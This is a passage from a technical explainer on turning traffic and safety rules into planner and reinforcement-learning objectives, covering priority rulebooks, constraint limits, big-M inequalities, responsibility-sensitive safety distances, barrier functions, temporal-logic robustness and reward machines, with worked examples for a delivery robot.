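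They tested the planner in a simulator with six rules, in this order of priority: avoid collisions, do not cross a solid line, do not cross a dashed line, line up with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and drive at 15 m/s or less. Each scene had a stationary car ahead.

| Situation | What the car did | Rule it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast to stop, gap in the left lane | changed lanes | dashed line |
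| Too fast to stop, no gap | passed on the shoulder | solid line |
| Slow enough to stop, no gap | stopped | minimum speed |
| Stationary car only partly in the lane | steered around it within the lane | none |

The planner used the same rules and weights in all four scenes, and its behaviour differed because of what was possible in each. Planning took about 0.09 seconds on average. With six rules, checking every combination of satisfied and broken rules could have required 64 optimisations, while this method needs two. However, the planner received the future movements of the other vehicles, and it may miss the best trajectory because it refines only one candidate.

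### Relaxing rules from the bottom up

Priorities can also guide a controller that treats rules as constraints. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) groups rules of equal priority and ranks the groups from most to least important. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it cannot, it relaxes rules, starting with the least important, and violates them as little as possible. For example, when a pedestrian steps into the road, the car may drop below the minimum speed or leave its lane to avoid a collision.

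The same procedure can also be used to evaluate a drive afterwards. A trajectory fails if the controller can find another that breaks the rules less, according to their priorities. A trajectory that crosses a line can therefore pass if the controller finds no better one. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to a car that sees only part of the road and replans as it goes. Veer and colleagues point out that the controller needs a reference path, whereas their own planner finds its own path.

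### Agreement with human judgement

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a priority order matches people's views of reasonable driving. Sixty-five people watched pairs of videos of a simulated car driving through the same scene in two ways, and picked the more reasonable drive. They gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes. Most drives involved a compromise. The car broke four rules on average, and it broke none in only about 4% of the drives.

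Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these judgements. The rulebook could not rank 118 pairs of drives, mostly because one drive came too close to a vehicle on the left and the other to a vehicle on the right. On the remaining pairs, its rankings matched the crowd's combined judgement 78.9% of the time. Individual participants matched the combined judgement a median of 84.1% of the time, so even a very good rulebook would not reach 100%.

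Chang and colleagues later tested their own rulebook on the same data and compared it with three methods from the original study. The "rulebook with decision tree" is the experts' rulebook plus a small model that ranks the pairs the rulebook cannot.

| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Experts' rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Rulebook of Chang and colleagues | 80.9% |
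| Random forest | 82.3% |

Logistic regression here amounts to a weighted sum of the violation scores, with weights fitted to human judgements. It was about as accurate as the rulebooks, and the differences were small compared with the variation of roughly two to three points between test runs. Accuracy alone therefore gives little reason to prefer priorities to weights, though ordering the rules in the rulebooks did not require human judgements.

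A random forest can represent interactions between rules, yet it gained only a few points, possibly because the rules already contained the most important combinations of conditions. In Chang and colleagues' version, for example, one rule requires the car to slow down if it is approaching a pedestrian or cyclist above a set speed and is about to come within a set distance. The scenes were also simple, with sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

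The definitions of the metrics also affected the results. When Chang and colleagues tested whether the car's centre, rather than its whole body, was on the correct side of the road, 69 of the rulebook's preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points.

Chang and colleagues also let the order of priority vary from scene to scene, which raised agreement with the crowd's judgements to about 86%. Some of this gain may come from fitting, since they chose each scene's order by how well it matched those judgements. But one case shows why a fixed order can fail. When several pedestrians walked up to the car, the default rulebook favoured a sudden manoeuvre to gain distance, while most people wanted the car to hold its course. The pedestrians had caused the lack of distance, and Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations that the car causes from those that others cause.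 The metric would then account for who caused the violation, as Censi and colleagues' metric does for collisions.

### Small gains that outweigh large losses

A strict priority order stops minor discomforts from adding up to outweigh a collision, but it also rules out sensible trade-offs between rules. For example, if clearance ranks above delay, a route that passes a person at 1.51 m is preferred to one that passes at 1.50 m, even if the first route takes an hour longer.

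In a rulebook, a violation metric is zero once the car complies. If the required clearance is 1.5 m and both routes keep that distance, the faster one wins. But on a pavement where every route passes within 1.5 m, a centimetre of extra clearance again determines which route the car takes.

A designer might therefore ignore differences in clearance below some tolerance, but this can make preferences go round in a circle. Take a tolerance of 10 cm and three routes:

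| Route | Clearance missing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 cm | 20 minutes |
| Q | 8 cm | 10 minutes |
| R | 16 cm | 0 minutes |

Q beats P because their clearance counts as equal and Q is faster. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because their clearance differs by 16 cm, which is more than the tolerance. Rounding every shortfall to fixed bands, such as 0–10 cm and 10–20 cm, prevents this cycle, but a tiny difference still determines the ranking when two shortfalls fall on either side of a band's edge.

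Aggregating rules works better when the designer wants to trade one off against another. For example, clearance and delay can have equal rank and be combined in a weighted sum, while injuries rank above both. Censi and colleagues treat only human safety's place at the top as settled and leave the other priorities open to discussion. The designer still has to choose weights within each group, and the objection to strict ranking still applies between groups.

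In reinforcement learning the problem is harder to avoid, because almost every action slightly changes the probability of a collision. If the expected number of collisions comes first and any difference counts, the lower goals will hardly ever affect the choice of action, and the best policy may be to stay parked. The review by Abouelazm and colleagues includes one strictly ordered system, published by Li and Czarnecki in 2018. It sets a threshold for each goal, and when several actions meet the threshold for one goal, the choice between them depends on the next. The four goals are correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort.

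Abouelazm and colleagues object that someone has to tune these thresholds by hand and that the method cannot give two goals equal importance. They recommend rulebooks, which they describe as free of thresholds. Rulebooks do allow equal ranks, but someone still has to choose the limit in a metric such as "clearance below 1.5 m", and a learning agent would still need a rule for which differences in risk are small enough to ignore.

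## Constraints that apply only under stated conditions

A learning agent can avoid weighing every tiny difference in risk if the designer sets a fixed limit on risk. It may then use any policy that stays within the limit, and it picks the one that earns the most. This is a *constrained decision problem*. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, write it for a self-driving car as

maximise J(π), subject to D(π) ≤ η

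where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, D(π) is its expected total cost, and η is the limit. Their cost combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, for everyone on the road.

### A limit compared with a price

An agent will break a penalized rule whenever it gains more by doing so than the penalty takes away. Suppose a person is within 2 m of the delivery robot at 40% of its steps. One version of the robot loses 10 points for each step at which it moves fast beside a person. Another version loses no points for this, but may do it at no more than 1% of all its steps.

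| Reward for a fast step | Share of steps fast beside a person, with the price | Share with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 1% |
| 4 | 0% | 1% |
| 20 | 40% | 1% |

The limit holds no matter how valuable speed becomes. But violations within the limit carry no penalty, so the robot commits as many as the limit allows, even when it gains almost nothing from them. A designer can prevent this by also adding a small penalty for these violations.

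A single reward generally can't rank policies the way a limit does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers an agent with two rewards, one of which has to reach a set level. Policies that fall short of the level are ranked by that reward, and policies that reach it are ranked by the other. The paper proves that a single reward can reproduce this ranking only in trivial cases, such as when every policy reaches the level. A designer who cares only about the best policy may still be able to use a single reward, because any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal under some reward. But training on a hard task rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too.

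### Why two separate limits are not enough

Suppose the designer limits each condition separately, so that the robot may move fast at 10% of its steps and be near people at 10% of its steps. Three robots can all use both allowances in full but combine them differently:

| Robot | Fast | Person near | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down for people | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Ignores people when choosing its speed | 10% | 10% | 1% |
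| Moves fast only beside people | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If condition A holds for a share a of the time and condition B for a share b, both hold for at least a + b − 1 of the time (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. To guarantee through separate limits that both hold no more than 1% of the time, the designer would have to limit one condition to 1%, so the robot could hardly ever move fast or hardly ever go near anyone.

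The combination of A and B needs its own cost. If A and B each equal 1 when their condition holds and 0 otherwise, and each step has a cost of A·B, then limiting the average cost to 1% limits the share of steps on which both conditions hold to 1%, which is what the designer wants to control.

### Lagrange multipliers

Many training methods handle a limit by turning it back into a price. They look for the policy that maximises

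J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight of zero or more on the cost. The training algorithm adjusts λ itself, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. For any fixed λ, the agent is maximising a weighted sum of reward and cost.

This automatic tuning cannot add an interaction that the constraints leave out. With separate limits on speed and closeness, the algorithm subtracts λ₁A + λ₂B from the reward, which has the same form as the separate penalties p and q that failed earlier.

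Even with a cost for the combination, a fixed multiplier λ may not lead to the right policy. If moving fast earns 4, the robot gains 4 − λ from speeding past someone, so it speeds past everyone if λ is below 4 and past nobody if λ is above 4. The best policy under the 1% limit speeds in one of every forty steps beside a person. When λ is exactly 4, that policy earns the same as any other behavior near people, so maximizing the penalized reward may not produce it.

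*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same difficulty with an agent that monitors two places, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. From the base it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either one it can stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time at each of the three places.

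The agent now receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at R₁ and λ₂ for each step at R₂.

| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | return to base every other step | only half the time is left for R₁ and R₂, which need two thirds |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | stay at R₁ | no time at R₂ |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | stay at R₂ | no time at R₁ |
| Both exactly 1 | anything | every policy earns the same |

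Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers part of what the agent observes. The multipliers track how far behind the agent is on each requirement. In training, the agent learns what to do for every combination of multipliers, and in use, the multipliers keep changing. Suppose λ₁ is 0.9 and the agent spends a round of ten steps without visiting R₁. With the step size used in the paper, λ₁ rises by half the shortfall, 0.5 × 1/3, to about 1.07. If λ₂ is lower, the agent now goes to R₁ and stays. After a full round there, it has exceeded the requirement by 2/3, so λ₁ falls by 0.5 × 2/3, to about 0.73, and the agent leaves.

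Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement, and that smaller adjustments bring its reward closer to the optimum. They tested the method in a simulation where the agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs.

A guarantee about averages is better suited to monitoring than to pedestrian safety. Under this method, the delivery robot would speed past everyone for a while, then slow down for everyone until its average recovered. If the designer allows no violations, a weighted sum with an interaction term is enough, because any fixed λ above 4 makes the robot slow down beside people. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that some policy can meet each requirement with room to spare, which is impossible when the limit is zero and costs cannot be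 negative.

### Writing conditions as inequalities

A planner that computes the robot's next few seconds can enforce a rule at every moment instead of on average. In *Control of systems integrating logic, dynamics, and constraints*, Bemporad and Morari (1999) proposed a way to combine physical motion and logical rules in one optimisation problem. Each rule becomes one or more linear inequalities in the yes-or-no conditions. Engineers call the problem *mixed-integer* because it has both whole-number variables and continuous ones such as speed.

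For the delivery robot, A + B ≤ 1 forbids moving fast beside a person and allows everything else. To penalize that combination instead of forbidding it, a designer can add a variable z, subtract 10z from the score, and require z ≥ 0 and z ≥ A + B − 1. Maximizing the score then makes z as small as the constraints allow, which is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. In effect, z is the product A·B, computed without a multiplication that would make the problem harder to solve.

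| Rule | To forbid violations | To price them at 10z, with z ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Not A and B together | A + B ≤ 1 | z ≥ A + B − 1 |
| Not A, unless B | A ≤ B | z ≥ A − B |
| Trouble if exactly one holds | A = B | z ≥ A − B and z ≥ B − A |

If the combination added a bonus instead of a penalty, the planner would set z as high as the constraints allow, so the designer would also have to require z ≤ A and z ≤ B.

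No weighted sum with a single limit can represent the last rule in the table. Several inequalities together can, because each one excludes a different situation. A ≤ B excludes A without B, and B ≤ A excludes B without A. Morari, in *Hybrid System Analysis and Control via Mixed Integer Optimization*, gives a general method for translating any combination of "and", "or" and "not" into such inequalities.

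### The constant that links a condition to a measurement

The planner also needs a link between the variable A and the robot's actual speed. Suppose the robot's top speed is 3 m/s. The inequality

speed ≤ 1 + 2A

limits the speed to 1 m/s if A is 0 and to 3 m/s if A is 1, so the robot can move fast only if the planner sets A to 1. Similarly, distance ≥ 2 − 2B keeps the robot at least 2 m from people unless B is 1. Together with A + B ≤ 1, these inequalities enforce the rule on real speeds and distances.

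The number that multiplies A is usually called *M*, or "big M", because it must be large enough to remove the limit when A is 1. If M is too small, the rule becomes too strict. With speed ≤ 1 + 0.5A, for example, the robot could never exceed 1.5 m/s, even on an empty pavement.

Some designers therefore choose a huge M, such as 1,000,000, but this can switch the rule off. Computers make small rounding errors, so solvers treat values very close to 0 as 0. The Gurobi solver's documentation, *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, gives the default margin as 0.00001. With M at 1,000,000, the planner could set A to 0.000002, which counts as 0, and still get a speed limit of 1 + 2 = 3 m/s. The robot could pass people at top speed while the solver counted the rule as satisfied. With M at 2, the same margin adds only 0.00002 m/s.

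*Rank-one Convexification for Sparse Regression* (2019) reports tests of statistical models that could use only a limited number of variables. On solar flare data, the solver CPLEX quickly returned solutions that broke this limit, because a large M let variables count as switched off while they still affected the model.

A huge M can also slow the solver down. Solvers commonly begin with an easier problem in which A may take any value between 0 and 1, and use the answer to rule out many combinations. If A = 0.000002 already permits full speed, the rule has almost no effect on the easier problem, so the answer rules out few combinations. *OptArgus* (2026), which describes a system that looks for errors in optimisation models written by language models, lists setting M too high and setting it too low as mistakes. In its scheduling example, with times up to about 100, an M of 1,000,000 makes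 the easier problem nearly useless, while an M of 10 may forbid legitimate schedules.

The best M is the smallest one that still lifts the limit fully. Gurobi also accepts rules of the form "if A = 0, then speed ≤ 1" without an M, though these may take longer to solve.

Even with good constants, the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. Two conditions at each of 20 future moments give 40 variables and about a trillion combinations. Solvers usually exclude most of them without checking each one, but a robot has to allow for the worst case. Morari points out that the planner can stop early and use an adequate plan it has already found.

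### Two distances in responsibility-sensitive safety

A well-known rule for self-driving cars has the form "not A and B together". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents *responsibility-sensitive safety*, a model developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. The model defines two safe distances between any two cars, one along the lane and one across it. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe.

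The lengthwise distance assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes hard, and that the car behind speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes more gently. The safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2c

or 0 if this is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front, ρ the reaction time, a the acceleration during that time, b the braking of the car behind, and c the hardest braking of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should help set these values. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the reaction time is 0.5 s, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². Then

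d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.4 m

The safe sideways gap assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the reaction time and then correct their course. If both cars are driving straight, with sideways acceleration and braking both at 1 m/s², each moves 0.25 m towards the other. With a margin of 0.1 m between them, the safe sideways gap is 0.6 m.

| Situation | Lengthwise gap | Sideways gap | Dangerous? |
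|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side in neighbouring lanes | 0 m, unsafe | 1.5 m, safe | no |
| Following in the same lane | 45 m, safe | 0 m, unsafe | no |
| Following too closely | 30 m, unsafe | 0 m, unsafe | yes |
| Side by side, much too close | 0 m, unsafe | 0.5 m, unsafe | yes |

Suppose a designer gives each unsafe distance its own penalty of 10 points per second. A car driving normally beside another loses 10 points per second, and so does a car following another at a safe distance. To avoid the lengthwise penalty, a car would have to stay about 40 m ahead of or behind every car in its own and neighbouring lanes.

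Overtaking would also incur a large penalty. A car at 25 m/s that passes one at 20 m/s has an unsafe lengthwise gap from 72 m behind the other car until 26 m ahead of it. If each car is 4.5 m long, this takes more than 20 seconds and adds over 200 penalty points, even if the sideways gap is safe throughout. Lowering the penalty enough to make overtaking worthwhile would also weaken the penalty for following too closely. The two penalties would work as a yes-or-no check with a limit of 15 on their sum, because only the dangerous situations score 20.

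In the model, the two distances also determine how a car should respond. If the lengthwise distance was the last to become unsafe, the car behind must brake. If the sideways distance was the last, the cars must stop moving towards each other. If another driver fails to respond properly, a car must also take evasive action when it can do so without causing another accident.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every car responds in this way on a road where all lanes follow the same course. Separately, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about moving systems, to prove that the lengthwise rule prevents collisions. The proofs depend on the assumed values, so the gap may be too short if a car in front can brake harder than c. Assuming unlimited braking would remove the last term of the formula and increase the gap from 40.4 m to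 65.4 m, because the car would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary.

### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* lets a robot act freely while it is far from breaking a rule and restricts it more as it gets closer. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, define safety by a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every moment, the controller must satisfy

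rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the simplest case, α(h) is a constant times h.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 m from a person who is standing still, so h = distance − 2, and let α(h) = 0.5h. The robot may then approach at no more than 0.5 × (distance − 2) metres per second. The limit is 2 m/s at 6 m, 1 m/s at 4 m, and 0 at 2 m. A *safety filter* takes the action that the robot's ordinary controller proposes and makes the smallest change needed to satisfy the inequality.

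Barrier functions combine in the same way as the driving rules that Xiong and colleagues learned from data, with the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or". The delivery robot complies if it is slow *or* far from people, so its function is

h = the larger of (1 − speed) and (distance − 2)

with speed in m/s and distance in metres. At 3 m/s and 5 m from a person, h is 3. At 0.8 m/s and 1 m, it is 0.2, and at 3 m/s and 1 m, it is −1. If the designer instead gave the filter two separate barriers, one for speed and one for distance, the robot would have to satisfy both. It could then never move fast and never pass close to anyone.

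Taking the larger value has a sharp corner where the two values are equal, and the robot's commands may jump there. Molnar and Ames replace it with a smooth formula:

h = (1/κ) × ln(e^(κh₁) + e^(κh₂)) − b/κ

A larger κ makes the formula follow the corner more closely, and b is a safety margin. Without the margin, some violations can count as safe. For example, with κ = 2 and b = 0, a robot moving at 1.1 m/s at 1.9 m from a person breaks the rule but has h = 0.25. With b = ln 2, h never exceeds the true value, so no violation counts as safe, but the rule becomes stricter. At 1 m from a person, the robot must stay below about 0.7 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

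Molnar and Ames tested the method on a simulated rectangular robot that had to get around a rectangular obstacle. The robot is safe if it is to the left of the obstacle, to the right, above it or below it, so the rule has four conditions joined by "or". The robot reached its goal without a collision. When they used the exact maximum instead of the smooth formula, the commands jumped at the corner, which real motors may not be able to follow.

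Rules with more conditions can require a separate constraint for each of many combinations. For example, "at most 10 of 20 conditions may hold" means that every group of 11 must include at least one false condition, and there are 167,960 such groups. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for rules about how many of a set of constraints must hold. The method uses only the original constraints instead of one for each combination, and the paper demonstrates it on a group of patrolling agents.

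### When no action meets every constraint

A robot that is following a rule now may be unable to follow it a moment later. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 3 m/s, 2.5 m from a person who is standing still, and can brake at 2 m/s². It complies with the rule because the person is more than 2 m away. But slowing to 1 m/s takes (3² − 1²) / (2 × 2) = 2 m, so if it is heading straight for the person, it will still be moving faster than 1 m/s when it enters the 2 m zone. Molnar and Ames's guarantees do not rule this out, because they assume the robot's commands have no upper limit.

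The designer can put the braking distance into the condition. If this robot may travel at 3 m/s only when it is at least 4 m from people, it always has room to slow down for someone standing still. The lengthwise distance in responsibility-sensitive safety includes braking distance for the same reason.

Constraints can also conflict. If people walk towards the robot from both ends of a narrow passage, backing away from one moves it towards the other. Either constraint alone is easy to satisfy, but no action satisfies both. Combining the two barriers into one function does not help, because when the robot is exactly halfway between the two people, moving in either direction reduces its distance to the nearest person.

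Some conflicts can be avoided if all the rules push in the same direction. On an ordinary multi-lane road, responsibility-sensitive safety only limits how fast a car may accelerate along the road, so the car can calculate a limit for each neighbour and obey the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if a car also had to speed up when someone approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once. Conflicts can still arise where routes of different shapes meet, because one neighbour may require the car to continue straight while another requires it to follow a curve. The model therefore needs further rules about right of way.

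When a conflict does arise, Xiao and colleagues relax rules in order of priority. An agent in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) instead tracks the cost it has already incurred and considers only actions that should keep the total within the limit. If no such action exists, it chooses the one with the lowest expected future cost. In a simulated highway task, this agent learned to drive safely but was too cautious, and adding a penalty to its reward corrected the excess caution.

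The fallback needs to distinguish a small violation from a large one. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that sets the reward to minus infinity once the agent exceeds its limit. This gives the agent the strongest possible reason to stay within the limit, but after a violation every option scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prevent further harm. The paper's own method uses a finite penalty that depends on how the action changes the agent's position relative to the limit.

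A planner can do something similar with a *slack variable*, which measures how far a plan exceeds a limit. For the delivery robot, the limit beside a person becomes "speed ≤ 1 + s", where s is at least 0 and each unit of s carries a penalty. If the robot can't brake in time, the planner still finds a plan and keeps s as small as possible. But the penalty must be larger than the reward for going faster. If each extra metre per second earns the robot 2 points and incurs a penalty of only 1, the robot will break the limit beside everyone it meets, even when it has room to slow down.

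## Writing conditional rules in formal logic

An inequality such as A + B ≤ 1 can enforce the delivery robot's rule, but it is hard to read and applies to one moment at a time. In formal logic, the designer can write the rule much as a person would say it:

always (if a person is within 2 m, then speed is at most 1 m/s)

Logicians define "if p, then q" as "not p, or q". The part in brackets is therefore true whenever nobody is near the robot or the robot is moving slowly. It is false only when the robot moves fast near a person, so it is the same rule as "not A and B together".

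"Always" makes this a formula of *temporal logic*, which describes how conditions hold over time. Three operators are enough for most rules:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always p | p holds now and at every later moment | the robot always stays off the cycle path |
| eventually p | p holds now or at some later moment | the robot eventually reaches the customer |
| p until q | q holds at some point, and p holds at every moment before that | the robot waits until the light is green |

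The standard "until" is stricter than the everyday word. If the light is broken and never turns green, a robot that waits forever violates "waits until the light is green". A designer who wants to allow this has to write "waits until the light is green, or always waits".

Linear temporal logic (LTL), the oldest of these languages, describes the order of events but has no operators for durations. *TR2MTL* (2024), which translates traffic rules into logic with a language model, therefore uses *metric temporal logic* instead, where formulas can include time limits such as "within 3 seconds". *Signal temporal logic* also has time limits and works in continuous time.

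### A motorway rule with an exception

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated German motorway rules into metric temporal logic. They first wrote each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then turned it into a formula. Their rule for following distance is roughly this:

always (if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not start to cut in during the last 3 seconds, then the car keeps a safe distance from it)

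The exception protects a driver whose gap suddenly becomes too small because someone else cut in. When both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of about 11 m.

| Time since the other vehicle started to cut in | Gap | Does the car comply? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 m | yes, because the exception applies |
| 4 seconds | 10 m | no |
| 4 seconds | 12 m | yes |

The software checks the formula separately for each vehicle in sensor range, so when a vehicle cuts in, the exception for a short gap applies only to that vehicle.

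Here the exception is in the "if" half of the rule. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) also puts exceptions there, but another of the motorway rules has them in the "then" half. If a car drives faster than a vehicle to its left, then one of three things must be true: the vehicle on the left is in slow or queuing traffic and the car is only slightly faster, a broad line separates the two, or the car is on an access ramp beside free-flowing traffic. The two forms are equivalent because "if p and not e, then q" and "if p, then q or e" are both false only when p is true and q and e are false.

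The law doesn't quantify words such as "slightly", so Maierhofer and colleagues had to choose numbers for them. They defined "slightly faster" as faster by less than 20 km/h, and a car as being in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. Formal logic makes these thresholds explicit but doesn't determine what they should be.

They then checked recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long.

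| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.9% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not pass on the right | 99.2% |
| Form an emergency lane in slow traffic | 100% |
| All eight rules checked | 36.6% |

A car that had to satisfy every formula would therefore drive quite differently from most people. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extended the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

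### Measuring compliance

A formula is either true or false, but a planner choosing between two bad options needs to know which is worse. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of logical driving rules, counts it as an advantage of temporal logics that they can also measure how robustly a car complies. This measure, the *robustness* that Veer and colleagues used in their ranked reward, is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false. It starts from simple measurements and follows the structure of the formula:

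| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| distance is at least 2 m | distance − 2 |
| speed is at most 1 m/s | 1 − speed |
| not p | the robustness of p with its sign reversed |
| p and q | the smaller of the two values |
| p or q | the larger of the two values |
| always p | the smallest value of p over time |
| eventually p | the largest value of p over time |

The robot's rule means "the distance is at least 2 m, or the speed is at most 1 m/s", so at any moment its robustness is

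ρ = the larger of (distance − 2) and (1 − speed)

This has the same form as the barrier function for the robot. The table compares it with a sum of the two excesses, which adds the shortfall from the 2 m distance, in metres, to the speed above 1 m/s, in metres per second.

| Situation | Distance − 2 | 1 − speed | Robustness | Sum of excesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m away at 1.8 m/s | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
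| 1.5 m away at 0.5 m/s | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| 3 m away at 1.8 m/s | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |

Only the first situation breaks the rule, and only the first has negative robustness. The sum penalises all three.

### Problems with the size of the number

The sign of the robustness is reliable, but its size depends on the units of distance and speed, as did the size of the earlier penalty based on the smaller of two violations. The designer can divide each measurement by a typical amount, such as 0.5 m for distance and 0.2 m/s for speed, but choosing those amounts is much like choosing weights.

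Like that penalty, robustness can stay the same when speed changes. At 1.5 m from a person, slowing from 1.8 to 1.5 m/s leaves it at −0.5. A learning agent rewarded with this number has no incentive to start slowing down unless it discovers that slowing further would increase the reward.

"And" and "always" lose even more information because they keep only the smallest value, so once the robot has made one bad mistake, smaller ones do not affect its score. A trip with thirty moments at −0.5 gets the same score as a trip with one such moment, and a better score than a trip with a single moment at −0.6.

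This matters more when vehicles often break several rules at once. In the motorway recordings, the shares of vehicles that broke each rule add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% broke at least one rule, so fewer than 2% can have broken more than one. Taking the smallest value across the rules would therefore have hidden little in these short recordings.

Designers can replace the smallest value with a smooth formula like that of Molnar and Ames, which responds to all the values:

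−(1/κ) × ln(e^(−κρ₁) + e^(−κρ₂))

Suppose two rules have robustness −0.5 and −0.4. With κ = 2, the formula gives −0.80. If the robot improves the second value to 0.4, the result rises to −0.58, while the exact minimum stays at −0.5. But the smooth formula can give the wrong sign. If the robot obeys both rules with a robustness of 0.1, the result is −0.25, which looks like a violation. Raising κ to 20 changes the result to 0.07, but a large κ also makes the result depend almost entirely on the worst value again.

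Another option is to multiply each rule's robustness by a positive weight, which keeps its sign but can change which rule has the smallest value and so determines the score. A designer can also apply the logic at each moment separately and add up the violations over time. With a violation of 0.5 at each bad moment, the trip with one such moment gets a penalty of 0.5, and the trip with thirty gets 15. This avoids the false penalties of the sum of excesses, because the designer works out whether the robot broke the rule at each moment before adding.

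### Rules that need a memory

Suppose the operator adds a rule that after bumping into something, the robot must not move fast until a technician has checked it. The bump, the speeding and the check happen at different times. If the robot's sensors record only its position, its speed and the people nearby, a fast step after a bump looks the same as a fast step with no bump before it.

The solution is to keep track of the relevant past with a *finite automaton*, a small set of states with instructions for moving between them. In the bump example, the designer may want a high penalty for the first fast step after a bump and a lower one for each repetition. That takes three states:

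| Current state | What happens | Penalty | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | no bump | 0 | Cleared |
| Cleared | a bump | 0 | Check due |
| Check due | a slow step, no check | 0 | Check due |
| Check due | a fast step, no check | 10 | Rule broken |
| Rule broken | a slow step, no check | 0 | Rule broken |
| Rule broken | a fast step, no check | 5 | Rule broken |
| Check due or Rule broken | a technician checks the robot | 0 | Cleared |

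On one trip, the penalties might be as follows:

| Step | Event | State before | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | Cleared | 0 |
| 2 | bumps into a bollard | Cleared | 0 |
| 3 | slow | Check due | 0 |
| 4 | fast | Check due | 10 |
| 5 | fast | Rule broken | 5 |
| 6 | check | Rule broken | 0 |
| 7 | fast | Cleared | 0 |

The robot does the same thing in steps 1, 4, 5 and 7, but the penalty depends on the state. If each fast step still earns 4, the robot loses a net 6 on the first violation and 1 on each repetition, so it is best off staying slow. A penalty of 1 for repetitions would be too low, because the robot would lose 6 once and then gain 3 on every later fast step. Speeding would give it a net gain if it could take at least four fast steps in total before the check.

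An automaton that determines rewards is called a *reward machine*. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) explain the idea in *Reward Machines* with an office robot that should deliver coffee without stepping on decorations. When the robot picks up the coffee, the machine moves to a second state. Entering the office in that state earns a reward of 1, while entering it before the robot has the coffee earns nothing. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode without a reward.

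The agent needs the machine's current state as part of its input, because otherwise it cannot tell when moving fast is allowed. With that state included, the reward again depends only on the current step, so ordinary learning methods apply.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also show the agent the whole machine, which lets it learn more from each step. When the robot moves fast before any bump, the training algorithm can calculate the reward the same step would have received in "Check due" and "Rule broken". The robot can then learn about the penalty without bumping into anything, which helps with the shortage of dangerous examples that makes interaction weights hard to estimate. The calculation would be misleading if a bump also changed how the robot moves, for instance by damaging its brakes.

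A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. A rule that allows three bumps per trip needs five states, for zero, one, two, three and more than three bumps. No reward machine can express "never have more bumps on the left than on the right" for trips of any length, because the difference it would have to store can grow without limit.

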